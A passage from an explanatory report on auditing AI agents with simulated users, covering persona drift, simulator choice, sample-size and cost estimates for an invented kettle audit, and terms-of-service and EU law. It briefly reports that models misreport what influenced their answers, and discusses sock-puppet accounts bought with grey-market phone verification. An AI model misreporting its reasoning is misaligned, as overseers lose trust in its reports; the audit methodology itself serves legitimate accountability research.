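where the sum runs over the possible traits X. In a randomised trial with real people, the last term would be P(X | L), because random assignment gives both coaches the same mix of men and no conversation can change how fit a man was before it began. A language model works from all the text in front of it, so the coach's words can change the user's supposed past.

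Drift in a simulated user's persona could also distort an audit that measures only the system's answers. A simulated user that has begun to write like an athlete will ask an athlete's questions and probably get a harder training plan. Bisbee and colleagues checked that their personas kept to their political positions while arguing with ChatGPT and Grok, but a persona can hold the same positions while its implied age or education changes.

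Lin and colleagues detect drift with a negative control, a question about something the conversation shouldn't affect, such as the simulated user's race or citizenship. They ask it in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't influence the main result, then calculate the total variation distance between the answers in the two conditions. In the invented example, asking whether the man was already an athlete would give a distance of ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. An auditor should also run the same coach twice to measure the baseline noise.

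The health coaches are only an illustration, but Lin and colleagues did run experiments with simulated survey respondents and with simulated users who asked an agent about a book or film. The agent had instructions to speak either well or badly of the title. The personas initially gave only an age and sex. Most models drifted substantially, although two of the older and smaller ones hardly drifted when discussing films. The researchers think weaker models may be worse at inferring a person's other traits from a conversation.

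They address this by filling in the missing details. They ask the simulated users in both conditions about a relevant trait, pick one of the answers at random for each persona, add it to that persona in both conditions, and start again. In the coaching example, both copies would now have the same level of fitness. Over several rounds, this often reduced drift, and the estimated effects changed at first and then settled. With GPT-OSS-20B, however, drift hardly fell in the conversations about books and films.

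In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status to the personas made drift worse for several models, while questions closely related to the topic reduced it. An auditor who writes a long demographic profile may therefore still get drift, as with a short one. A stable estimate can also be wrong, because no persona covers every relevant trait and a control question detects drift only in traits related to it. Each added detail also narrows the range of people the simulated users represent.

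### The case against assistant models as users

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, Kang (2026) argues that many of these failures come from using the wrong kind of model. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text by many different people, and at this stage it is called a base model. Developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant. Kang argues that this second stage suppresses the ambiguity and variety of ordinary writing, so an assistant model told to play a user produces fewer of the vague, stubborn and off-topic messages that real users send.

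Kang compared models before and after this training, using five collections of recorded English conversations. One test measured how well each model predicted what people wrote. On Reddit conversations, the base version of Qwen3-14B was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 13 equally likely options. After further training, the figure was 86. For Mistral-Small-24B, it rose only from 11 to 13, so the damage seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains the assistant.

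Another test used conversations about planning a trip, in which each user had a private list of preferences. When the other person opened with a greeting, the real user and the base model returned it, but the assistant model asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Assistant models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. The counting method exaggerates this difference because it detects a preference more easily when the model copies the wording of its instructions. Still, the result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulated customers reveal too much at once.

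Base models had less of an advantage over assistant models in matching the order of people's conversational moves, such as asking for something and then giving a detail. Over sequences of three turns, the distance from human patterns, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.33 for base models and between 0.32 and 0.39 for assistant models.

In Kang's alternative, the Tandem model, a base model writes several possible messages and an assistant model chooses one without rewriting it. This reduced the distance to 0.28 while keeping nearly all of the base model's variety. Because base models continue a text instead of following instructions, Kang gives them a persona as a first-person life story, which a base model also writes. On three Pew Research Center surveys, models with these backstories came closer to the public's distribution of answers than models with conventional personas did.

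A model that can give realistic survey answers, or write a realistic next message in a recorded conversation, can't necessarily simulate a realistic user of an agent. Real people had written the earlier turns in the recorded conversations, but an auditor's simulated user has to continue from its own earlier messages and keep pursuing its task. The models in these tests also had only 7 to 24 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

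Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that staying on task is a serious difficulty. They tested four models specially trained to imitate users or human-like conversation, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, well below the best general-purpose model. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to the models' limited ability to follow complex instructions. They did not test a Tandem model or a base model with a backstory, so Kang's proposal could still work on such tasks, but nobody has shown that it does.

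### A simulated user that others can check

Whatever model an auditor chooses, outsiders need a way to see what the simulated user was meant to do and whether it did so. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, a tutorial for the SIGIR conference on information retrieval, propose writing this down in separate parts. The most important can be applied to a restaurant search as follows:

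| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Traits, preferences, knowledge and style of interaction | A vegan who is new to the city and writes short messages |
| Contract | The task and its limits | Find dinner for Friday under $40, and mention diet only if the suggestions don't suit |
| Trace | Inputs, actions, stated reasons, times, and the model and its settings | Every message sent and restaurant chosen, with the model's version |

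A person then plays the same persona under the same contract, and the auditor compares the two traces. Suppose the simulated user mentions being vegan in its first message and the person doesn't. The model may have failed to follow the contract, or the persona or contract may have been unclear. The person may have interpreted the role unusually, or the model might behave differently on another run. The auditor records the evidence for each explanation, revises the persona or contract, and tries again.

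Ma and colleagues describe a single comparison of this kind as a way to diagnose problems, not as statistical validation. One person's choices can't show what vegans in general would do, and a person playing a vegan may not behave like one. The tutorial presents a framework but doesn't test whether it makes simulated users more realistic. The reasons stated in a trace are weaker evidence than the messages and actions, since models often misreport what influenced them, as Kantharuban and colleagues found.

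### How much realism an audit needs

Kang, like Zhou and colleagues, wants simulated users that behave like people. Morosini and colleagues set a lower standard for their accounts on X, which only had to follow a fixed policy and be realistic enough to trigger personalisation. The choice of standard depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Lin and colleagues distinguish internal validity, which is whether the difference between two conditions has the cause the researcher claims, from external validity, which is whether the result applies to real people. Fixed behaviour mainly helps with internal validity, and humanlike behaviour mainly helps with external validity.

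| Audit question | What the simulated users need |
|---|---|
| Can a remembered habit override an explicit request? | Fixed messages, with only the memory changed |
| How often does this happen to the public? | Realistic requests and histories, in realistic proportions |
| Does the system treat two groups differently when they write the same thing? | Fixed messages, with only the group label changed |
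| Do two groups get equally good results in practice? | Faithful behaviour for each group |
| Are users satisfied with the results? | Real people, at least as a check |

Simulated users don't need to behave like real people when an audit tests what a system can do. If an agent lets a memory of steakhouse bookings override a request for vegan food, it has failed, even if no real person would have phrased the request that way. But an agent that passes this test might still fail with vaguer requests. A null result may also mean that the simulated behaviour wasn't realistic enough to trigger personalisation.

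Questions about frequency and quality need the higher standard, most clearly when they concern satisfaction. When GPT-5.1 rated Zhou and colleagues' conversations, it overestimated how human-like people had found the agent by 55% of the rating scale. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the conclusions hold.

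The two standards can also conflict. The health coaches show that a fixed prompt doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour in a conversation. If Lin and colleagues are right that drift comes from a model's skill at inferring a coherent person from context, a more convincing simulated user could make comparisons between two systems less reliable.

Auditors can avoid some of this conflict by collecting opening messages from real people and sending them, word for word, from every account. If 200 people write down how they would ask for a vegan dinner, some will write short, vague requests that an assistant model would seldom produce. Since every account sends the same messages, drift can't affect the agent's first answer. If a language model writes the later messages, auditors still need control questions to check for drift.

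## What an audit costs and how many simulated users it needs

Calls to a language model are now one of the cheaper parts of an audit. An auditor who runs an agent through an API can collect more than a thousand answers for a little over $100, while an auditor of a commercial product may spend thousands of dollars on accounts and staff. The number of simulated users needed depends mainly on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect and how similar the answers from one account are to each other.

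### What auditors pay for

Chandio and colleagues, who studied YouTube audit methods, say the cost of creating accounts may be prohibitive because platforms often require a verified phone number for each account and use CAPTCHAs to stop automated sign-ups. They give no dollar amounts. A grey market sells phone verification, largely for scams and bot networks. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of a verification in the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. These prices are a lower bound. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. An auditor who uses ordinary phone numbers will pay more.

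Platforms also ban auditors' accounts. During the audit in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five bots, and it banned another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there. When an account is banned, the auditor also loses the history they spent time building.

If the features under study come only with a paid plan, each account needs a subscription. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) uses $20 a month as the typical subscription price.

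Auditing from several locations adds the cost of renting computers there. *Googling the Big Lie* (2024) ran 360 simulated users on rented computers in Ohio, Northern California and London, so that the searches came from local IP addresses. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) also ran 360 at once in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* and collected 812 megabytes every seven minutes, which would come to about 167 gigabytes a day. When they doubled the number to 720, their server couldn't keep up, and they got only 15% of the expected Google image results in the Chrome browser. Search engines also changed their page layouts without notice, so the team had to test and adjust its tools before each collection.

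Watching videos takes machine time, and Chandio and colleagues estimate that one YouTube audit can take thousands of hours. They suspect that a video starts to influence recommendations after about 30 seconds, and Haroon and colleagues' puppets watched each video for that long. At 30 seconds each, 9.9 million viewings take 82,500 hours, compared with 3.3 million hours at 20 minutes each. Chandio and colleagues also found no detectable difference between clicking on a recommended video and loading its address directly, which is easier to program.

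The language model that plays the user adds little to the cost of an audit. *APS* (2026) reports a cost of $60.14 for 800,000 calls to a cheap model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to simulate 100,000 people. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday behaviour, used GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It estimated costs from token counts, and the actual bills were about 2% lower. Prices can change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported on 30 July that OpenAI was cutting Luna's price by roughly 80%.

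The agent under audit usually costs more per call. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. Web search adds $10 per thousand searches, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads in the results. Audits without search can be almost free. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which checks whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises, takes 250 short requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

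The cost of labelling depends on how much checking each answer needs. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 checked benchmark tasks for errors at an average cost of about $0.60 each. A model that only has to sort short answers into categories can label each one for less than a cent.

### How many runs a comparison needs

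This example audit uses invented rates. Every simulated user asks a shopping agent for an electric kettle that will last ten years and says that price doesn't matter. In one group, each user has a history of clicking on the cheapest kettles and toasters, which conflicts with the request. Users in the other group have equally long histories of clicking on garden plants, as a placebo. An answer counts as following the conflicting history if the first kettle it recommends costs less than $30.

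Some answers will meet this definition by chance. Suppose 24% do so in the garden group, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 34% in the bargain group. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it exists (the "power" of the test) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of independent runs per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

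where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power. Here n is 7.85 × (0.1824 + 0.2244) ÷ 0.01, or about 319.

Runs from the same account aren't fully independent, because they share a history. One history might happen to contain a brand that the agent tends to recommend, for example. If each account makes m runs and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same account, the auditor has to multiply n by the design effect:

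Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten runs per account and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The auditor then needs about 606 runs per group, or 61 accounts. The two groups together need 122 accounts and 1,220 runs.

An auditor who overlooks the correlation might use 32 accounts per group, with ten runs each. The chance of detecting the rise would then be only about 53%, even though 320 runs per group may seem like enough. If the analysis also treats the runs as independent, the risk of a false alarm increases from 5% to roughly 15%.

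Making more runs from each account helps only up to a point:

| Runs per account | Accounts per group if ρ = 0.1 | Accounts per group if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 319 | 319 |
| 10 | 61 | 176 |
| 50 | 38 | 163 |
| No limit | 32 | 160 |

An auditor can estimate the correlation in a small pilot before paying for the rest of the accounts. (The table doesn't apply to the 20 accounts per cell that Morosini and colleagues planned on X, because they measured shares of posts instead of a yes-or-no outcome.)

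The calculation also assumes that one run doesn't affect the next. In a product with memory, the agent may remember from the first conversation that this user wants a durable kettle, which would weaken the effect of the click history in the remaining nine. If the auditor can't prevent this, the safe choice is one run per account, which takes 638 accounts instead of 122.

### Pricing the kettle audit

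The auditor could run this design in two ways. In the API version, the auditor writes 122 click histories and gives one to the model with each request. Suppose a run takes 20,000 input tokens, 1,500 output tokens and four searches. With GPT-6.2 Sol, it costs

20,000 × $0.000002 + 1,500 × $0.00001 + 4 × $0.01 = $0.095

so 1,220 runs cost $116. With GPT-6.2 Astra, they cost $317. The request is fixed, so no model has to play the user. If the agent asked questions and GPT-5.6 Luna answered them, using 10,000 input and 500 output tokens per conversation, this would add about $3 to the whole audit.

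In the product version, auditors build up a click history on each of 122 paid accounts at a real shopping service, then send the request to the service's agent from each account. For this illustration, we assume that one month's subscription per account covers both steps.

In either version, GPT-6.2 Sol labels the answers, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 50 for each one. Two people then each check the same 200 answers, spending two minutes on each. On 20 November 2026, Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, recommended paying them at least $12 an hour and required at least $8. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, universities and non-profits pay an additional fee of one third of participants' pay, and companies pay about 43%. At $12 an hour and the university fee, the human check costs $213.

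| Item | API version | Product version |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, at the US grey-market average | None | $32 |
| Subscriptions for one month | None | $2,440 |
| Calls to the agent | $116 | In the subscription |
| Labelling by a model | $5 | $5 |
| Human check of 200 answers | $213 | $213 |
| Staff time at an assumed $50 an hour | $2,000 (40 hours) | $6,000 (120 hours) |
| Total | $2,334 | $8,690 |

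The totals leave out rented machines and replacements for banned accounts. The staff hours are guesses, but calls to the agent would be the main expense in the API version only if those guesses were far too high. If the kettle audit needed a separate account for each conversation, subscriptions alone would cost $12,760.

Labelling is this cheap only because the audit measures price. To find out whether a recommended kettle would really last ten years, someone would have to research each model. An agent would do this for $0.60 per answer, or $732 in total, but people would also need longer to check its work than to check prices.

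### What multiplies the bill

Halving the difference an audit must detect roughly quadruples the number of runs it needs. Detecting a rise from 24% to 29%, rather than to 34%, takes 1,219 independent runs per group. Smaller differences also take more runs to detect with other measures. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking that hosting companies supply the genuine version of a model, needs 15 repeats of each prompt to detect a large difference and 159 to detect one that is a tenth as large on its scale.

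Adding personas need not increase the number of runs if the auditor wants only an average over all of them, because the same 122 accounts can represent 122 different shoppers. If the auditor wants a separate result for each of ten personas, the audit grows tenfold, to 12,200 runs. If the history raises the rate by ten points more for one persona than for another, detecting that difference takes about four times as many runs as detecting a ten-point effect in the original audit.

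Some personas also produce less usable data. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), simulated travellers planned trips with chat assistants. The assistant recorded 78.8% of the choices a trip required with a neutral traveller, but only 53.2% with a sceptical traveller who kept comparing options. If only 53.2% of kettle conversations ended with a recommendation, the auditor would have to start 1,139 conversations per group to get 606 usable ones. Dropping the unfinished conversations could also bias the comparison if one history makes users harder to satisfy than the other.

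In the API version, a history of 200,000 tokens adds $0.40 to each run of GPT-6.2 Sol, or $488 in all. OpenAI charges less for text it has recently stored ("cached"), so the auditor can pay $0.50 to store each history for 30 minutes and then $0.02 for each of the nine later runs that reuse it. This reduces the extra cost to about $83. In the product version, a longer history mainly takes more time, and each additional month of browsing adds $2,440 in subscriptions.

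The auditor can measure extra outcomes in the same answers with hardly any extra calls, but has to correct for multiple testing. For example, testing each of five outcomes at the 1% level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. This raises the number of runs per group from 606 to 903, and the number of accounts from 61 to 91.

An auditor may also have to start again when a new model is released. By 21 November 2026, OpenAI's price list included newer versions of two of the models Hagar had tested. Repeating the kettle audit every month for a year would cost about $1,400 in API calls, or $29,000 in subscriptions. The auditor can save money by repeating a few cheap questions regularly and running the full audit only when the answers change. This won't catch every relevant change, since a company could alter its memory system without affecting the answers to those questions.

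### Paying real users instead

Real users already have accounts and histories, so the auditor doesn't have to build them. The kettle audit could recruit 319 people who mostly browse for bargains and have each make the request twice, once with personalisation on and once with it off, in random order. That number is enough even if one person's two answers are no more alike than two strangers' answers. If they are more alike, the audit needs fewer people.

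Paying these participants for 15 minutes each at Prolific's recommended rate would cost $1,276, including the university fee. If only one person in ten has a suitable history, the auditor has to screen 3,190 people, and paying the 2,871 unsuitable ones for two minutes each would add $1,531. The total of about $2,800 is close to the $2,440 for simulated users' subscriptions, and the real users need no training period.

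However, the auditor can't control what else is in these accounts. Switching personalisation off removes all of it, so the experiment measures the effect of all the data the agent has on these people, including data unrelated to their clicks. Simulated users are better for isolating the effect of click history.

Real users also become expensive when an audit has many questions. Wang, Ho and Koyejo, who paid their 800 participants $12 an hour, limited their survey to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer versions in pilot tests. Prolific doesn't charge for participants who drop out, but the people who stay may not be typical. Asking 800 people all 514 of the team's MMLU questions, at one minute per question, would cost about $110,000 at current rates. A model can answer the same questions through an API for a tiny fraction of that.

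But a larger sample reduces only random error. In the same study, the models recommended Tesla in 93% of API runs and 35% of real accounts. An auditor could estimate the API figure to within about half a percentage point with 10,000 runs, and the real-account figure to within about nine points with 100 users. The 100 users would still give a far better estimate of what the public sees, because more API runs would not reduce the 58-point gap.

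The kettle audit has the same limitation. Its API version can precisely measure how much a history of bargain hunting changes the recommendations of one model that uses the auditor's search tool, but not how often shoppers get a kettle they didn't ask for. If the full ten-point effect occurred in the real product, but only one shopper in 20 had a history that conflicted with the request, the overall rate would rise by half a point. To estimate the overall increase, the auditor needs to know how common such conflicts are among real users, and more simulated runs can't determine this.

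## Terms of service, law and research ethics

To run the product version of the kettle audit, a researcher has to open 122 accounts for shoppers who don't exist and let a program operate them. Companies' terms of service usually prohibit one or both of these things. Breaking the terms raises three separate legal questions:

| Question | Who takes action | What matters most | What the researcher risks |
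|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a computer crime? | A prosecutor | Whether the law treats the access as unauthorised | A criminal conviction |
| Is it a breach of contract? | The company, in a civil court | Whether the terms bind the researcher, and what the breach cost the company | Damages, or an order to stop |
| Can the company close the accounts? | The company, without a court | The company's own reading of its terms | The accounts and the histories built up in them |

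A researcher can be safe on the first question and still lose on the other two.

### What the terms prohibit

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" or to bypass rate limits. In March 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, listed the effective date of OpenAI's terms as 1 January 2026. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission.

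A script that types questions into either company's chatbot and saves the answers breaks the terms, but it can send the same questions through the API. However, a June 2025 copy of OpenAI's agreement for businesses forbids customers to configure the services to avoid usage limits, which could apply to an auditor who splits one study between several API accounts. Running the agent in an open harness, as Hagar did, avoids consumer accounts.

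Researchers who type the questions by hand, as in the study of the Pravda network, avoid the ban on automation but are still subject to the rules on identity. OpenAI requires users to give accurate information when they register. The May 2024 version of Google's general terms listed fake accounts as an example of deceptive use.

The terms of the company whose model plays the user also matter. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to represent its models' output as human-generated. On X, GPT-4o only chose actions and published no text. An auditor might break this rule by having ChatGPT write a persona's messages and pasting them into a rival's chatbot, although it is debatable whether anyone can misrepresent something to a chatbot.

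X's terms of January 2026 banned crawling and scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without prior written consent, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Under the terms, anyone who requested or viewed more than a million posts in 24 hours owed X €15,000 per million, as ConductAtlas recorded. Few audits come near this limit. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara would have reached it only if they had collected their nine million posts in about nine days.

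X changed its terms again on 9 October 2026. In its notice, X emphasised that users are responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf. This probably refers to X's own AI features, but a researcher who lets a language model control an account has little reason to expect more leniency.

### Computer crime in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer crime, punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. If a website's terms determine who is authorised, breaking them could be a crime.

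In 2016, a group including Christian Sandvig, first author of *Auditing Algorithms*, asked a federal court in Washington to rule on this. By 2020 the remaining plaintiffs were Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who had worked with Hannák on the audit of Google Search. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring websites to test for discrimination, and argued that prosecuting them would violate their freedom of speech.

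In a preliminary ruling in 2018, Judge John Bates thought that most of the group's plans were legal but that the fake accounts would break the law. He changed his mind in *Sandvig v. Barr* in March 2020, holding that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. Such terms give poor notice of what is criminal because they are long, few people read them, and companies can change them at any time. Treating them as the test would also let private companies decide what counts as a crime. Bates read the Act as covering people who get past a barrier that checks who they are, such as a password. Someone who registers under an invented name and logs in with their own password has not broken into anyone's account.

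*Sandvig* is much narrower than people sometimes suggest when they cite it as permission for researchers to break terms of service. Bates found that the plan wasn't a crime, so he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protects this kind of research. He had no contract claim to decide either, because the researchers had sued the government, not a website. The ruling doesn't bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

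The Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money, although he was allowed to use the database only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does so by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. It also observed that the government's reading of the Act could criminalise using a pseudonym on Facebook.

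This helps auditors, because an account that asks a chatbot ordinary questions uses only what every customer can use. But the Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. A company has a stronger argument that the gate is down if it has banned a researcher in writing, or if it has blocked the researcher's accounts and the researcher has returned under new names.

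### Breach of contract

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* shows that a computer-crime claim and a contract claim over the same conduct can have different outcomes. hiQ, a data analytics company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that this probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and by using contractors who created false identities on the site. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A good motive doesn't by itself excuse a breach, though a court might be more sympathetic to a university than to a business when it calculates damages.

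Whether an auditor is logged in can also matter. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit logged-out users from scraping public pages. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and other companies claim that their terms bind every visitor. It is also little help to someone auditing a chatbot's memory, because the memory is tied to an account.

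A company that sues for breach of its terms normally has to show what it lost. This is difficult when the audit is small. The kettle audit, for example, would pay the shopping service $2,440 in subscriptions and ask it only 1,220 questions. A clause like X's, which sets a fixed sum per million posts, is meant to let the company claim damages without proving its loss.

### How platforms have responded to research

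The three best-known disputes between platforms and outside researchers did not involve sock puppets. One concerned New York University's Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for targeting them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It cited its privacy obligations under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

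AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, also relied on volunteers with a browser extension. It studied which pictures Instagram put at the top of their feeds. In 2021, Facebook, Instagram's owner, complained that the project broke its terms and European data protection law. AlgorithmWatch took Facebook's remark about "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue and ended the project. Facebook said it had only wanted the group to comply with its terms.

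In July 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had scraped posts for a report on hate speech and had used another organisation's login to a social media analysis tool. X claimed that advertisers had left as a result and demanded millions of dollars. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing CCDH for its speech. On the contract claim, he found that X was trying to recover losses caused by CCDH's report, not by the scraping itself. X appealed.

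In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues hoped that audits with volunteers would be legally safer than audits with programs. The first two disputes show that a platform may object to both. Platforms have more grounds to object to sock puppets, because the accounts themselves are false, but they rarely need a lawyer to respond. TikTok banned the bots in the audit described earlier, which was enough to stop the research in Italy.

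The disputes also show how much researchers depend on a company's goodwill. A regulator sided with NYU's researchers, and CCDH won its case in the trial court, but Facebook was able to cut off one project and make another stop without winning a lawsuit.

### The right to data in the European Union

European researchers have a right that American ones lack. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These include risks to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that the article provides two routes:

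| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible in the service's interface | Non-public data |
| Who decides on the request | The company | A national regulator |
| Does the researcher need an institution? | No | Yes |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. About €40 million of this was for obstructing researchers who sought public data under Article 40(12). For five months after the rule took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked on the requests part-time.

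The Commission rejected several of X's reasons for refusing applicants access. According to Marsh and Seiling, a company can't charge for access, require applicants to belong to an institution, or reject them for living outside the EU. The research must contribute to understanding risks in the EU, but it can also cover other places. The Commission also found that X had broken the Act by prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. A contract term that is valid against the general public can therefore still conflict with European law when a company applies it to researchers.

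The Commission accepted X's plan to correct these faults on 15 July 2026. X promised free API access, faster and fairer screening of applications, and new terms stating that eligible researchers may scrape public data (Samuel, 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). The board of national regulators had considered the plan as a whole insufficient. Samuel notes that the Commission disclosed few details of the new screening, so researchers will have to apply to find out how it works. X is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government backed that challenge in September (ABC News, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

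Researchers can sue for access to data themselves. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, unlimited access to public data for a study of the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the ruling treats Article 40(12) as a right that researchers can enforce where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long. German courts expect applicants in urgent proceedings to act within a month or two, which leaves little time for the long exchanges of questions that X used to have with researchers applying for data.

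None of this gives anyone the right to run fake accounts. X's commitments cover scraping, screening and API access. Public posts also can't replace a sock-puppet audit, because they show what people wrote, not which posts X's algorithm chose for a particular user. Morosini and colleagues could not have measured the difference between the two feeds from a complete archive of public posts.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

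On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. The additional duties apply from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*), so researchers can't demand data from OpenAI under Article 40 until then. Google Search has had the same status since 2023. AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether the AI Overviews in Google's results take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

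It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not settled this. An audit of how ChatGPT picks news sources would be well within the rules, but an audit of health advice it gives without searching might not be.

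Article 40(12) may be of limited use for chatbots. It covers data that is publicly accessible in the interface, and most of what ChatGPT displays, particularly personalised answers, appears in private conversations.

Article 40(4) is more promising. A researcher could ask for records of which memories the harness gave the model, which search queries the model then wrote and which sources it cited. These would help show at which step a user's past behaviour entered the answer, which a black-box auditor can't observe. OpenAI could object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, since the Act lets companies ask regulators to amend a request on those grounds. Protecting real users' privacy would be another obstacle. A researcher could reduce this problem by requesting the records of their own simulated users after the experiment, when it no longer matters if OpenAI learns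 which accounts they are.

The research must also concern a systemic risk. A study of election news clearly does. The kettle audit is a harder case, but the Act's list of fundamental rights includes a high level of consumer protection, so an agent that steered millions of shoppers away from what they asked for might pose such a risk.

Article 38 of the Act could also help auditors obtain a baseline, because it requires very large platforms and search engines that use recommender systems to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. An auditor could compare answers with and without profiling in the same account. But it is open to argument whether Article 38 covers ChatGPT's personalised answers, because the Act's definition of a recommender system, which Meßmer and Degeling quote, refers to a system "used by an online platform", and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

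Very large services must also pay for independent audits of their compliance. These auditors can see far more than outsiders can, but the company hires them. Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that without clear standards these audits could become "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate. Outside audits with simulated users are one way to check the hired auditors' findings.

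### A safe harbour, and why companies resist

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers who test their systems in good faith and report problems responsibly. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue can still close their accounts. To prevent companies from admitting only friendly researchers, the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities help choose who is admitted, and would give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

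Companies support some outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have given researchers free API credits, and both have paid outsiders to find certain kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). The Google terms that listed fake accounts as deceptive also exempted the company's own safety and bug-testing programmes from their ban on jailbreaking. These offers are much less useful to an auditor who needs fifty consumer accounts with different memories than to someone who tests a model for dangerous answers.

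Companies have four main reasons for their restrictions, and some are better than others when applied to audits.

Fraud is the most serious concern, because an auditor's accounts look much like those of scammers and bot networks. If a company let anyone who claimed to be a researcher keep a hundred fake accounts, scammers would claim to be researchers.

Companies also want to stop competitors from copying their models by training on the models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, compared with ten in the kettle audit. This difference is obvious afterwards, but an automated system assessing a new account on its first day may not detect it.

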